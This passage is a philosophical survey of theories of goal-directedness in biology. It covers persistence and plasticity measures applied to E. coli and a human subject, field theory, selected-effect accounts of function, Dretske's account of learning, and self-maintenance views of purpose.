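Douglas Ehring raised a different objection to Nagel in 1984. As Lee and McShea summarise it, Nagel required a goal-directed system to be able to adjust its parameters until it finds the combination that achieves the goal. If the goal is impossible, no such combination exists, so on Nagel's account the system does not have that goal, even though people plainly do pursue impossible things.

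Impossible goals go beyond Scheffler's case of the missing goal-object, because his cat could catch a mouse on another day, while nobody can ever reach an impossible goal.

An impossible goal is less troublesome for this approach if the system can still get closer to it. Bedau notes that the approach does not require a system to attain its goal, only to oscillate around it or approach it ever more closely. The weak heater, for example, still warms its hut towards 20 degrees from many colder temperatures. Goals that cannot even be approached are harder to account for. Someone who has never heard of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes might spend years looking for the largest one, trying many methods and returning to the problem after every interruption. Each new prime leaves infinitely many larger ones, so the search never gets any nearer to its end. The person persists in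 the everyday sense of the word, but has no path towards the goal to return to. The largest prime is the goal, it seems, because the person has it in mind.

### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea put the search for a definition aside. They took systems that people generally agree are goal-directed and measured how persistent and plastic they are. They treat persistence as a bias. A disturbance leaves an entity at some point in space, and it makes no difference what pushed it there, so its persistence is how much more likely than chance it is to move towards the goal from that point:

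P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

Here P is persistence, N is the number of moves the entity makes in some region, G is the number of those moves that bring it closer to the goal, and R is the probability that an entity moving at random in that region would get closer. P is 1 if every move brings the entity closer, and 0 if the proportion of moves that do so is what chance would give.

On an open line R is 0.5, because one of the two directions leads towards the goal. Near a boundary R can be higher. A bacterium at the edge of a dish with food in the middle will tend to move inwards whether or not the food attracts it, and the higher R corrects for that. In a corner from which every possible move leads towards the goal, R = 1 and P is undefined, because nothing could do better than chance. P can also vary from place to place. Lee and McShea imagine a blindfolded person looking for a pizza in a field,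 who can smell it only from within 10 metres. Averaging that person's moves inside and outside that range would be misleading, so they calculate P separately for each band of distance.

Plasticity needed more revision. Sommerhoff and Nagel asked whether a system can reach its goal from various starting points. On an unbounded line or plane, however, something that wanders at random will also get to the goal eventually. Lee and McShea therefore ask how much longer the path becomes when the entity starts further away:

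Q = 1/S

Plasticity is Q = 1/S, where S is the slope of the best-fit straight line when path length is plotted against starting distance from the goal. An entity that always heads straight for the goal has S = 1, so Q = 1. If each extra metre of starting distance adds four metres to the path, S = 4 and Q = 0.25.

For their first demonstration, Lee and McShea used recordings of *E. coli* provided by Remy Colin and Victor Sourjik of the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology. The bacteria swam in a narrow channel between two reservoirs. One reservoir held methylaspartate, an attractant that the cells cannot digest, and the other held none, which created a steady gradient along the channel. Lee and McShea kept only the tracks that lasted at least two seconds and recorded each cell's position along the gradient every half second. They divided the channel, which was 1,022 units long,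 into 100-unit bands with a short one at the end, and counted a move as good if it took the cell towards higher concentration.

Over most of the gradient P was about 0.04. With R = 0.5 the formula becomes P = 2G/N − 1, so G/N = (1 + 0.04)/2 = 0.52, which means about 52 per cent of the half-second moves went towards the attractant. In the band from 200 to 300 units, 14,510 of 27,803 moves did so. If those moves were independent, the standard error would be about 0.3 percentage points, so an excess of 2 points over 50 per cent is unlikely to be chance. Consecutive moves can belong to the same run, which makes the true uncertainty larger, but all nine bands between 100 and 1,000 units showed an excess. P fell to about zero at the most concentrated end of the gradient and rose to 0.157 at the other. Lee and McShea attribute this to the filming, because tracks that left the field of view were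 more likely to be too short to keep.

To measure plasticity, they drew an arbitrary goal line at 300 units and used the cells that crossed it. The slope was 1.401, so Q was 0.714. With the line at 100 units, the slope was 1.994 and Q was 0.502.

These values look too high for a creature that goes the wrong way 48 per cent of the time. Suppose an entity takes steps of equal length on a line and goes the right way with probability p. Each step brings it closer by an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 step lengths, which equals P. Its average path to the goal is therefore the starting distance divided by P. For P = 0.04 the slope should be about 25, not 1.4 or 2. Part of the difference may arise because real bacterial moves vary in length, and because Lee and McShea fitted the slope to medians, which are less sensitive to a few very long paths. But the main reason is probably that they could use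 only the small minority of cells that reached the line during the recording, which would tend to exclude cells that wandered a great deal. They acknowledge that short paths were more likely to get into the data, but see no reason to expect a systematic effect on the slope.

The second demonstration used one person, a metal plate and a hidden source of heat. The plate carried a grid of 17 by 9 points about 2.5 cm apart. In each of 40 runs, the subject put a finger on the central point and moved it along the grid lines until it was over the heat source, whose position the experimenters changed between runs. On average, he first felt the warmth 3.9 grid units from the source.

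Persistence ranged from about 0.08 to 0.48 at distances of up to 12 units and was highest where he could feel the heat. Between 3 and 4 units from the source, 85 of his 120 moves (0.708) were good. The grid and its edges gave R = 0.442 there, so P = (0.708 − 0.442)/(1 − 0.442) = 0.48. Beyond 12 units the results were erratic, with some negative values and one perfect score based on two moves. The slope for plasticity was 5.673, which gives Q = 0.176.

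P was also above zero at distances where the subject could not feel the heat. Lee and McShea explain that he could see the edges of the plate and turned away from them to explore new ground, which often happened to take him towards the source. He wanted to find the heat, but neither the heat nor knowledge of its location guided those moves. A positive P can therefore result from a sensible way of exploring, unless R accounts for it.

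Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees, because the same subject was more persistent near the source than far from it. They also conclude that it is a composite, as intelligence may be, because the bacterium had low persistence and high plasticity while the human had the reverse. The claim about the bacterium is doubtful for the reason just given, but their thought experiment is a better argument that goal-directedness is a composite. One person thinks about a goal constantly but moves towards it in tiny zigzags, so that nearly every move is good but the path is very long. Another makes small random movements most of the time and occasionally takes a long stride straight towards the goal. The first has high P and low Q, and the second has low P and high Q. The two measures can differ in this way because P counts moves regardless of their size.

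They attach little importance to the difference between the two species because the set-ups were so different. They note that a human immersed in a gradient of methylaspartate would be concerned with drowning rather than food.

The measures also cannot be used to determine whether something is goal-directed, and Lee and McShea propose no values of P and Q above which a system would count. A marble released in a trough of thick oil would slide straight to the bottom without overshooting and score P = 1 and Q = 1, far above the bacterium. The user has to decide beforehand that the system has a goal and must also know where the goal is, so nobody can score the search for the largest prime. The measures assume that the goal attracts the entity, so they do not apply to a rabbit running from a fox. They also assume that neither the goal nor the entity's way of responding to it changes during the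 trial. Human desires and unobservable thoughts would also be difficult to measure, because nobody has worked out what space a train of thought moves through.

### Field theory

Daniel McShea began working in 2012 on field theory, an account of what persistent and plastic systems have in common, and developed it with Gunnar Babcock. The theory holds that a goal-directed entity always sits inside a larger field that directs it. The field is present wherever the entity wanders, so it can redirect the entity after a disturbance, which explains persistence. The entity can also enter the field at any point, which explains plasticity. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, give the example of sea turtles that use the earth's magnetic field to find the beach where they hatched.

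Babcock and McShea's favourite example is the dung beetle. After taking a ball of dung from a pile, a beetle needs to get away in a straight line before other beetles steal the ball. Researchers fitted some beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the night sky. These beetles became disoriented, while beetles that could see the Milky Way kept to a straight path. Babcock and McShea conclude that an account of the beetle's nerves and muscles leaves out what guides it. They accept that the beetle needs those mechanisms but say a mechanism inside the beetle cannot supply new information about which way to go.

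The experiment shows that the beetle needs the sky, but it is less clear that the sky directs it. Two beetles on opposite sides of a dung pile see practically the same stars, yet they have to walk in opposite directions to get away from the pile. So the Milky Way works as a compass but does not point away from the dung. Something in the beetle has to fix the heading and keep it constant relative to the stars. The theory is more convincing for a bacterium in a food gradient, because the field itself has a direction that leads to the food.

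Under field theory, the marble does count as goal-directed, though only minimally, since a gravitational field directs it to the bottom of the bowl. The same is true of a rock falling down a well. McShea and Babcock say that a system's degree of goal-directedness depends on how many levels of fields and guided parts are nested inside one another, and on how many such hierarchies operate side by side. The marble has one level, while the beetle has several between its eyes and its legs, along with other systems for avoiding obstacles, finding mates and regulating its body.

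The amount of nesting is a different scale from the one McShea and Lee used. A marble in oil ranks first in persistence and plasticity but last in nesting. Anyone who says that goal-directedness is a matter of degree therefore has to say which scale they mean. Of the two, nesting matches the ordinary judgement that the beetle has more of a goal than the marble. But nesting is a fact about how a system is built, so if nesting is the measure, the behaviour that first suggested the theory no longer determines how much of a goal a system has.

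Field theory does not treat the rock as an agent. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, compare two swimmers moving away from a beach. A rip current carries one out against their will, while the other swims out to escape noisy children. The theory counts both movements as goal-directed, but only the second as the act of an agent, because it is guided mainly from inside the swimmer. Babcock and McShea suggest that wanting peace and quiet may be a large-scale field of neural activity that directs smaller motor centres within it, though they qualify this with "perhaps", and it is the most speculative part of the theory. A bacterium has a little agency because it controls its own flagellum, whereas a rock has almost none because it controls no part of itself.

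Earlier critics objected that explaining goals by outside guidance could not account for agency. Babcock and McShea reply that a field is outside the thing it guides but need not be outside the organism. For example, the chemical gradients that direct an embryo's cells are outside each cell but inside the embryo.

Critics also complain that the theory calls too many things fields. Babcock and McShea define a field as any physically extended structure that acts consistently on something inside it, and their examples include advertising, friendships and the bank of a lake that channels rain into the water. They reply that the concept of a mechanism is just as permissive. That may be true, but people don't use the presence of a mechanism to decide whether something has a goal.

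García-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, develops the objection that the theory is too broad. He distinguishes terminal processes from targeted ones. A terminal process follows the thermodynamic tendency towards equilibrium and ends in increased entropy, as when a cup of coffee cools to room temperature. A targeted process uses the same tendencies to stay away from equilibrium, as when a mammal burns food to keep its body warmer than its surroundings. Field theory does not make this distinction, so it puts the marble and the mammal on a single scale. García-Valdecasas also argues that living things generate their own sources of guidance and are directed towards themselves as well as towards external fields. He thinks field theory overlooks this because it is modelled on artefacts, and he suggests that it could adopt his distinction.

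Babcock and McShea could adopt the distinction between targeted and terminal processes without giving up much. They already distinguish internal from external guidance, and they could describe targeted processes as a subclass in which the system produces the fields that guide it. They could also question whether the distinction separates living things from nonliving ones. McShea and Babcock had earlier used the example of a hurricane, which draws on warm, moist air, forms an eye and an eyewall that help keep the air flowing, and recovers from disturbances. It stays far from equilibrium for days, yet nobody thinks it is alive. García-Valdecasas might answer that a hurricane only speeds up the release of heat from the ocean and so is terminal overall, but he would then have to explain why the same is not true of an animal, which also speeds up the breakdown of its food.

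His distinction also does not capture everything that the behavioural criteria were meant to explain. The homing torpedo corrects its course and can find the ship from many starting points, but it does nothing to maintain itself and is destroyed if it succeeds. If only targeted processes have goals, the torpedo has no goal of its own, and its pursuit of the ship needs some other explanation.

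## Goals fixed by a history of selection

The torpedo's pursuit of the ship is easier to explain once we know that engineers built it to hit ships. Nobody built *E. coli*, but it has many of its parts because similar parts helped earlier bacteria survive and reproduce. Several philosophers have concluded that a thing's purpose depends on this kind of history, and that its present behaviour is only evidence of its purpose.

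### Wright's two clauses

Larry Wright proposed the simplest version in 1973, in the paper that contains his plankton example. As he worded it in 1976, the function of X is Z if:

(a) X is there because it does Z, and

(b) Z is a consequence (or result) of X's being there.

Peter Godfrey-Smith remarks on how short this is. Through the 1960s, philosophers had become used to definitions of function at least six lines long.

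A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Both result from the heart's being there, so both satisfy (b). But animals have hearts because hearts pump, so only pumping satisfies (a). Clause (b) rules out cases like oxygen, which is in the blood because it combines readily with haemoglobin. Combining with haemoglobin is how the oxygen gets into the blood, not a result of its being there, so it isn't the oxygen's function.

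Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, recalls a counterexample that Christopher Boorse published in 1976. A gas hose leaks, and the leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The poisoning is a consequence of the leak and explains why the leak is there, but nobody would call it the leak's function.

Ruth Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, found a deeper problem in Wright's use of "because". Wright refused to read clause (a) as a claim about what things like X had done in the past, so what X does now would have to explain why X is there now, and he never explained how it could.

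### Selected effects

Millikan and Karen Neander both took the "because" to refer to past causes. Philosophers call the result the selected-effect theory of function.

Under the definition Millikan first gave in 1984, an item can acquire a "proper function" in two ways. It has a direct function if it is a copy of earlier items that did something, and exists partly because they did it. It has a derived function if something else produces it as a normal means of carrying out the producer's own function. For example, a chameleon's colouring mechanism has the direct function of matching the skin to the background. The pattern it produces today may be one that no chameleon has had before, but the pattern still has the derived function of hiding this chameleon on this branch.

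Neander's definition, which David Buller quotes, covers only organisms. Under it, a part's function is whatever parts of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and led natural selection to favour the genotype behind the part. Inclusive fitness is success in passing on genes through one's own offspring or those of relatives. Hearts have thumped for as long as they have pumped, so selection preserved the noise too. But an animal whose heart did not pump would have died, however noisy the heart, while one whose heart pumped silently would have done just as well, so thumping is a by-product.

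On this reading, an effect can help to explain its own cause without any influence from the future. Justin Garson, who defends a broader version of the theory, gives the example of zebra stripes, which deter biting flies. Past zebras left more offspring because their stripes deterred flies, and so there are striped zebras today. This explains why the trait exists in the population, and the trait need not be common. About 1 per cent of male ruffs, a species of wading bird, look like females, and Garson holds that their unusual features have functions too.

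An obvious objection is that William Harvey described the function of the heart in the seventeenth century, knowing nothing of natural selection. Millikan answers that her definition is a theory of what functions are, like chemists' theory of what water is, and not an analysis of what people mean by "function". Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), thought it a mistake to give up conceptual analysis and defended the theory as an account of what modern biologists mean. Harvey's ignorance doesn't undermine either position, because someone can identify what a heart is for without knowing what makes that its function.

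### A standard that a system can fail

The main advantage of appealing to history is that it allows a trait to have a function it fails to perform. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function. A theory that defines function by what the heart can now do has trouble explaining this. Appealing to what hearts usually do doesn't help much, since Millikan points out that a typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate and is still a mating display. Resemblance to working examples is no better as a test, since a piece of driftwood can look just like an oar without having an oar's function.

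Millikan raises the same objection to Wright's account of goal-directed behaviour. For Wright, an animal does something for the sake of a goal if the behaviour tends to bring about the goal and occurs because it has that tendency. Millikan asks how strong the tendency has to be and sees no answer that isn't arbitrary. Lee and McShea avoid this question by declining to set a threshold for persistence and plasticity.

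The claim that a mouse tends to escape from cats under normal conditions requires an account of which conditions are normal, because a mouse underwater or without oxygen doesn't escape from anything. Millikan concludes that they must be something like the conditions in which the behaviour of the mouse's ancestors actually helped them survive. They cannot be the conditions that mice are usually in, because if someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, the remaining mouse's normal conditions would not become those of space. Nor can they be the best conditions for mice, which would include a world without cats.

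Defining goals by past selection resolves some cases that are difficult for the other accounts. If disease makes an animal's body keep the water in its blood at 85 per cent, the body is failing to meet its goal, however persistently it maintains that level, because selection favoured regulation near 90. A cat crouching at an empty mousehole is still hunting, because its ancestors got food by crouching at such holes. *E. coli* swimming towards a chemical it cannot digest is missing its goal if selection favoured the response because it usually led to food.

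A limitation of this account is that selection can favour a trait only for something that traits of its kind have already done. There is no largest prime, so nobody's ancestors found it, and no direct function could make finding it anyone's goal. Millikan answers that conscious intentions have functions that match their contents. The search would then get its goal from an intention, but that intention represents the goal. Where nothing represents the goal, selection can supply only goals that were sometimes reached in the past, plus any new variations that a mechanism like the chameleon's colour-changing mechanism can produce.

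### The bacterium and the bar magnet

Fred Dretske's example of the magnetotactic bacterium shows what a history of selection adds. These bacteria live in water and sediment and do badly where there is a lot of oxygen. Each contains a chain of magnetic crystals that turns the cell to line up with the earth's field, like a compass needle. In the northern hemisphere, the field slopes downwards as it runs north, so a bacterium that swims north along it also swims down, away from the oxygen near the surface. In the southern hemisphere, such bacteria swim south, which also takes them down.

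Suppose someone holds a bar magnet above the water in the northern hemisphere, with its south pole pointing down. Close to the magnet, the field points up. The bacterium lines up with the field as accurately as before and swims to the surface, where the oxygen may kill it.

The bacterium's internal mechanism is intact. Its crystals obey the same physics as Taylor's compass needle, and it follows the magnet's field as reliably as it followed the earth's. If we judge by persistence, its goal could be the magnet. The selected-effect theorist can say that something has gone wrong, because earlier bacteria survived by reaching water with little oxygen, and this one has not.

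Dretske saw a difficulty here. The crystals also helped earlier bacteria by aligning them with the local magnetic field, which is what they are doing under the magnet. If alignment is their function, the crystals have worked correctly and the bacterium has just been unlucky. Philosophers have a similar argument about frogs that snap at any small dark moving object. A history of selection gives us a standard of failure only once we have decided which of several past effects counts as the function.

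The theory also depends on getting the history right. In 2006, researchers reported that some magnetotactic bacteria in a Massachusetts pond swim south. On the usual account, this has no obvious benefit in the northern hemisphere. On the selected-effect theory, the behaviour may have an undiscovered function or none at all, and watching the bacteria swim is not enough to settle which.

### Selection within a lifetime

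Natural selection seems too slow to explain some functions. People have been reading for only a few thousand years, yet their brains contain structures that underlie reading. Garson discusses this case in *Function, selection, and construction in the brain*.

In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) proposed dropping the requirement of reproduction. On his account, an activity becomes a trait's function if it made the trait spread more than others in the same population or last longer than they did (differential retention). Neurons do not have offspring, but some last longer than others because of what they do, so on this account they can have functions. The account also covers trial-and-error learning. If an infant's piercing cry persists because it brings the father more often than a softer one, the cry has the function of getting his attention. Garson's main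 argument is that such histories explain why something exists and allow for malfunction, which were the reasons for accepting the original selected effects theory.

Garson's critics objected that his account would give functions to rocks. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, so the hard ones are there because they resisted erosion. But biologists do not attribute functions to rocks, and a rock that crumbles has not malfunctioned. Garson answered that the rocks are not a population, since the erosion of one has no effect on the others. Neander countered with a pile of rocks that grind against each other in the waves. Garson then required each member of a population to interact with many of the others, and his critics proposed rocks tumbling down a mountain or in a polishing drum.

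Peter Schulte thought the problem was that the rocks do not compete. A mouse that beats another to a food pellet harms its rival by the same act that benefits itself. A hard rock that grinds down a soft one gains nothing and wears itself away too. Garson accepted much of this but thought Schulte's criterion still included too much. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it harms the others as it benefits itself, but it is not competing with them. Garson also saw no reason to exclude cooperation. In his 2024 version, a population consists of individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects because each one's use of a common resource affects the others' ability to use it.

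The amendment excludes the rocks but has some odd results. Richard Lewontin imagined two strains of bacteria that multiply at different rates in a test tube without affecting each other, and he regarded this as natural selection. By Garson's definition, the strains do not form a population while food is plentiful, so the faster strain's enzymes get no function from helping it outgrow the other. Once food runs short, the same enzymes can acquire one. Garson requires interaction because other definitions let the investigator draw a population's boundary, as when someone counts the wolves of Idaho, and he doesn't want functions to depend on anyone's choices. That is a fair reason, but the result about the enzymes is still strange. It is also unclear what resource two ways of crying share, unless it is the occasions for crying.

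*Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* argues that Garson's theory is too liberal because it would let organisms acquire functions by competing with other species. Whether the requirement that members be of the same type excludes such cases depends on how broadly one defines the types.

Other philosophers would rather keep reproduction as a requirement for functions. Brandon Conley argued that Millikan's derived functions already cover the brain, because a synapse can get its function from an evolved mechanism that keeps useful synapses and removes others. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks*, also opposes Garson's generalization. Garson replies that requiring reproduction doesn't exclude every unwanted case. Clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection, as Bedau has argued, yet a crystal that fails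 to split is not defective.

### From a trait's function to a behaviour's goal

These are theories of function, and a further step is needed to get from functions to goals. Millikan takes it quickly. Her definition covers behaviours as well as organs, and she notes that people classify many behaviours, such as fleeing, stalking and hunting, by their purpose, whether or not they succeed. Okasha adds that one can usually restate the goal of a behaviour as the goal of the organism. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer climate, then that is also the swallow's goal.

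But many activities have functions without being pursuits of a goal. The heart's beating is one, and Butlin uses it to argue that having a function does not make something an agent. Sitting still on a tree trunk also has a function for a moth that escapes notice that way, but the moth may be doing nothing to bring about its escape.

One could add the requirement from the behavioural accounts, so that behaviour has a goal when it is persistent and plastic with respect to the effect that selection favoured. The moth would then have no goal in sitting still, but the regulation of blood water would have one, as Nagel wanted. This combination seems reasonable, because the history of selection identifies the goal and the behaviour shows that the system is pursuing it.

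A history of selection still leaves a gap, because people cite a goal to explain what an individual is doing now, while a function explains why a population contains a certain trait. Garson himself doubts that natural selection explains why any particular zebra has stripes. The explanation for that lies in the genes the zebra inherited and how it developed. Likewise, the crystals and the magnetic field are enough to explain why this bacterium is swimming upwards. Its ancestors' history explains why bacteria with such crystals exist, but doesn't act on the cell today.

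### Dretske on learning

Dretske tried to close this gap in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) by turning from evolution to learning. Butlin sets out his conditions for an action as follows:

1. Some type of internal state, R, correlates with a feature of the environment, E.
2. The system learns to produce a type of behaviour, B, when it is in state R.
3. It learns this partly because R correlates with E.

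Before a bird learns to eat red pellets, its visual system already enters a certain state when one is in view, but this state has no special connection with pecking. The bird pecks at various things, finds the red pellets good to eat, and comes to peck when its visual system is in that state. The state has acquired the new function of causing pecking because it indicates red pellets. If it had occurred with gravel instead, the bird would not have learned to peck in response to it.

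Dretske distinguished the cause that triggers a behaviour from the cause that connected an internal state to that behaviour. A pellet triggers today's peck, but the bird's visual state is connected to pecking because that state went with pellets in the bird's own past. So what the state indicates helps to explain what this individual does. Dretske held that the state thereby comes to represent the presence of a red pellet. On this part of his account, the bird needs to represent the pellet but not the outcome it is to reach, such as being well fed.

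Daniel Dennett objected in 1991 that it was unclear why learning should be needed, when evolution or design can also connect an inner state to suitable behaviour. One reply is that thermostats would otherwise count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this unsatisfying. Dretske had a better reason for requiring learning, which is that selection changes which bacteria there are, while learning changes how an individual animal is wired. But it is hard to see why that difference should matter so much for an animal born with the right wiring. A bird that hatched ready to peck at red pellets might behave on its first day just like one that had learned to.

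Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are also too weak, because a system could meet them by learning the right response to each input separately. He argues that a system has a goal only if its learning is also sensitive to how its outputs affect what it encounters next. A rat in a maze might learn to make a turn that brings no food, because the turn leads to a corridor with food in it. Feedback has then shaped the rat's behaviour over a whole episode, and the turn can be explained by how it helps the rat get the food. Butlin says he isn't describing what it is to have a goal in mind. He also applies the idea to the training of neural networks, though he grants that learning is an imperfect analogue of natural selection.

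The magnetotactic bacterium has no goal of its own by either Dretske's standard or Butlin's, assuming that it never learned to follow the field. Its parts do have functions, including the part that led it into the wrong water.

### Swampman and first appearances

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a nearby dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to go on writing philosophy. Davidson denied that the copy would have thoughts, since it had never met the friends it seemed to recognise. The example is a standard test for any theory that relies on history.

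Millikan uses a similar accidental double and accepts that nothing in it has a function. Its heart is not for pumping blood, and if the heart stopped, it would not have malfunctioned. When the double scratches an itch, the scratching has no purpose. She compares the double to fool's gold, which has the marks of gold but isn't gold. In practice, being so complex and so well suited to survival is an excellent sign of having functions, because nothing like that has in fact arisen without the right history.

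The comparison with fool's gold helps only up to a point, because a chemist can tell fool's gold from gold by how they react, while no test of the double's behaviour, however long, would distinguish it from the original. If someone locked its usual door, it would go round to the back, and most people would say that it was trying to get in. A deliberate copy, made by scanning a person and reproducing every part, could be identical to the double in every molecule, yet it would count as having functions on Millikan's definition because its heart would be a copy of one that had pumped.

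Butlin also accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent, but on his view it could become one by learning. Garson's theory should likewise give functions to Swampman's new habits once they have persisted because of their effects. This possibility of learning makes the conclusion easier to accept, although Swampman would still have no goals on the walk home. If learned habits got their functions only from an evolved learning mechanism, Swampman's habits would never gain functions, because its brain did not evolve.

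More realistic cases raise the same issue. The first animal with a light-sensitive patch might have avoided predators because of it, but no earlier patch had done so, so the patch had no selected effect. A defender can say that the first patch was useful by luck and that the patches of the animal's descendants had a function. This is more plausible than the verdict on Swampman, because one useful accident looks much less like purpose than a whole working body does. In 2011, Ulrich Krohs raised the same problem with new traits that arise from environmental influences on development, without selection for those traits. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* defends Millikan's derived functions, which allow a new trait to take its function from the older mechanism that produced it.

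### Artefacts

Millikan's derived functions also explain how a new invention can have a purpose even if it has never worked. Someone might design a can opener on a new principle and find that it doesn't open cans. It has no working ancestors, but it is still a can opener because its designer made it to open cans.

A thermostat with its heater wired backwards is defective. It drives the room away from 20 degrees, and its behaviour gives no sign that the room should be at 20. That standard comes from the manufacturer's purpose and the temperature the householder chose on the dial. A torpedo likewise gets its purpose from its engineers, even if it is the first of its kind and runs out of fuel with no target nearby.

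In these cases the device need not represent its goal, but the engineers had a sunken ship in mind and the householder had a warm room in mind. Millikan can trace such intentions back to human faculties that natural selection shaped, so she needs no purposes outside nature. But the torpedo's goal is still borrowed from its makers, as Nahas complained of the machines that cyberneticists took as their models. A bacterium has no maker to borrow a goal from, and its ancestors survived in water with little oxygen without having to intend to.

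## Three rival views of what a goal requires

A torpedo that misses its target is no worse off, but a bacterium that never finds food will starve. Some philosophers of biology hold that a goal must matter to the system that has it, so they think only the bacterium has one. Others think a goal must be represented inside the system, and still others think goals depend partly on how an observer describes the system. If any of these views is right, feedback, persistence and a history of selection are not enough to determine whether something has a goal.

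### Self-maintenance

In a 1953 critique of cybernetics, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that serving a purpose is different from having one. A thermostat serves the householder's purpose. If it breaks, the householder gets cold, but the temperature of the room makes no difference to the thermostat. A single feedback loop inside an organism likewise serves a purpose that is not its own. The loop that returns the enzyme CheA to its set point exists only because a bacterium builds and repairs it, so the goal it serves belongs to the bacterium as a whole.

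Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?*, developed this distinction into a theory. They argue that a living thing determines itself, in the sense that its activity helps to maintain the conditions it needs to exist, and that maintaining those conditions is its goal. Like selected-effect theorists, they explain why something exists by what it does, but they appeal to the present activity of a single organism rather than to its ancestors. Swampman would therefore have goals on his walk home, since his body would be maintaining itself as anyone's does.

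Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, reports a related criticism of the evolutionary theories. Natural selection requires organisms that already keep themselves alive and reproduce. If these activities are purposeful, purpose can't have originated with selection.

The theory relies on closure of constraints. A constraint is a structure that makes a process possible by limiting how it can go, and that the process leaves unchanged while it runs. A pipe constrains flowing water, and an enzyme constrains the reaction it catalyses. The water doesn't make or repair the pipe, but a cell makes its own enzymes. Some of these enzymes help release energy from glucose. Ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins, use that energy to build new enzymes as the old ones break down. Ribosomes also wear out, and the cell needs energy and working ribosomes to replace them.

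A set of constraints is closed if each one depends for its production or maintenance on another in the set, which in turn depends on the first, directly or through further constraints. A cell's constraints are closed in this sense, but the cell is still open to its surroundings, from which it takes in glucose. If the cell's activity stopped, the structures that carry it out would soon be gone.

A thermostat fails this test. Its sensor and switch constrain the current to the heater, but a warm room does nothing to produce sensors or switches. A factory made them, and someone will have to replace them when they break.

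The case is less clear if the thermostat hangs in a shed where frost would crack it. The sensor turns on the heater and the heater keeps frost off the sensor, so each depends on the other to maintain it. Bich's account still excludes the thermostat, because he also requires a system to keep constructing its own constraints. But it isn't obvious why warmth should matter to a system that builds its parts and not to one that only protects them.

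Bich thinks the 2014 theory has problems of its own. A thin layer of water heated from below can organise itself into a regular pattern of rolling cells. On some interpretations, this pattern constrains the water's movement in a way that helps maintain the pattern, so the theory might count the layer as having a goal. It might count some ecosystems too. The theory also leaves out most of what organisms do to stay alive. A cell makes ATP, the molecule that powers its processes, only when ATP is low. It divides only some of the time, and it makes only some of its possible proteins at any moment.

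Bich's solution is to add regulatory control, in which some constraints change what others do in response to conditions inside or outside the cell. For example, an enzyme called a kinase can switch other enzymes on or off when a signal molecule is present. On the revised theory, a living system has a goal because it maintains itself, and it actively pursues that goal because its regulators adjust its activities as conditions change.

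This gives defenders of feedback a good reply. Closure did not explain how anything pursues a goal, and the component Bich added senses a condition and corrects for it, much as Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had proposed. Defenders of feedback can also agree with Jonas that the torpedo gains nothing by hitting the ship. We still need to identify what the torpedo is steering towards, and we can do so from its control loop.

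Feedback alone doesn't settle Nahas's question of whose goal it is. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue in *A Matter of Time* (2026) that if we attribute agency wherever an observer can find a preferred state, we lose the difference between standards a system generates and standards a user imposes. But they also criticise parts of the self-maintenance tradition for treating agency as a basic property of life without explaining how it could emerge gradually from simpler matter.

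Selection theorists can cite Pacific salmon against the view that an organism's goal is to maintain itself. Most of these fish stop feeding when they enter fresh water, swim upstream, spawn and die. If their goal were to maintain themselves, this migration would defeat it. It is more natural to say, based on their history of selection, that salmon succeed when they spawn. Someone could reply that the self-maintaining system is the whole lineage of salmon, but that would make the self-maintenance theory very similar to the selected-effect theory it was meant to replace.

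### Goals in a web of habits

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama apply the idea of self-maintenance to behaviour, since a habit strengthens itself through use. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but that a web of interdependent habits can form an identity that the animal's actions maintain or damage. For them, a goal is a constraint on how behaviour unfolds within this web, and nothing in the animal needs to encode it explicitly.

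Many scientists have described goals as attractors, states that a system tends towards from a range of starting points, as a marble in a bowl tends towards the bottom. Barandiaran and Rama object that on this view a system could never fail, because wherever it ended up would count as its goal, and that the main goal of every living thing would be to die.

They therefore set out conditions on the whole course of an action:

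1. The goal has to shape the behaviour from the start. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note while out walking was not walking in order to find it.
2. While the action is under way, the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method. This condition covers what Nagel called persistence and plasticity.
3. Success or failure must make a suitable difference to what the agent does next. After success the agent moves on. After failure it adjusts its method, tries another or gives up in favour of something else that makes sense given its other goals.

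A faulty washing machine that endlessly repeats the same programme fails the third condition. A robot that stops when its task is finished may fail it too, because its instructions might simply have run out.

Barandiaran and Rama apply this to a mistake that infants make at around 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy at place A, and the infant finds it. After at least three such trials, the experimenter hides the toy at B while the infant watches. If the infant has to wait a few seconds before searching, it often reaches for A. Repeated reaching to A makes the mistake more likely. But if someone first moves the infant to the other side of the table, so that A and B change sides for the infant, it finds the toy at B, because it keeps reaching towards the same side of its body. Barandiaran and Rama explain the mistake as poor coordination between an established pattern of movement and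 the goal of getting the toy, an explanation that doesn't depend on what reaching was for in the infant's ancestors.

This is a plausible account of how the mistake happens, but to call it a mistake we must already know that the infant wants the toy and isn't just trying to reach A. Barandiaran and Rama would look at what the infant does after finding A empty. Defenders of persistence can reply that this is more behaviour, which a machine could match. A delivery robot might find a road closed, try two other routes, give up and go on to the next parcel. Barandiaran and Rama would say that the robot is indifferent to the failure, whereas people who give up may feel frustration, regret or relief. But they could no longer use the robot's behaviour as evidence of its indifference, and would have to rely on its lack of a self-maintaining web of habits.

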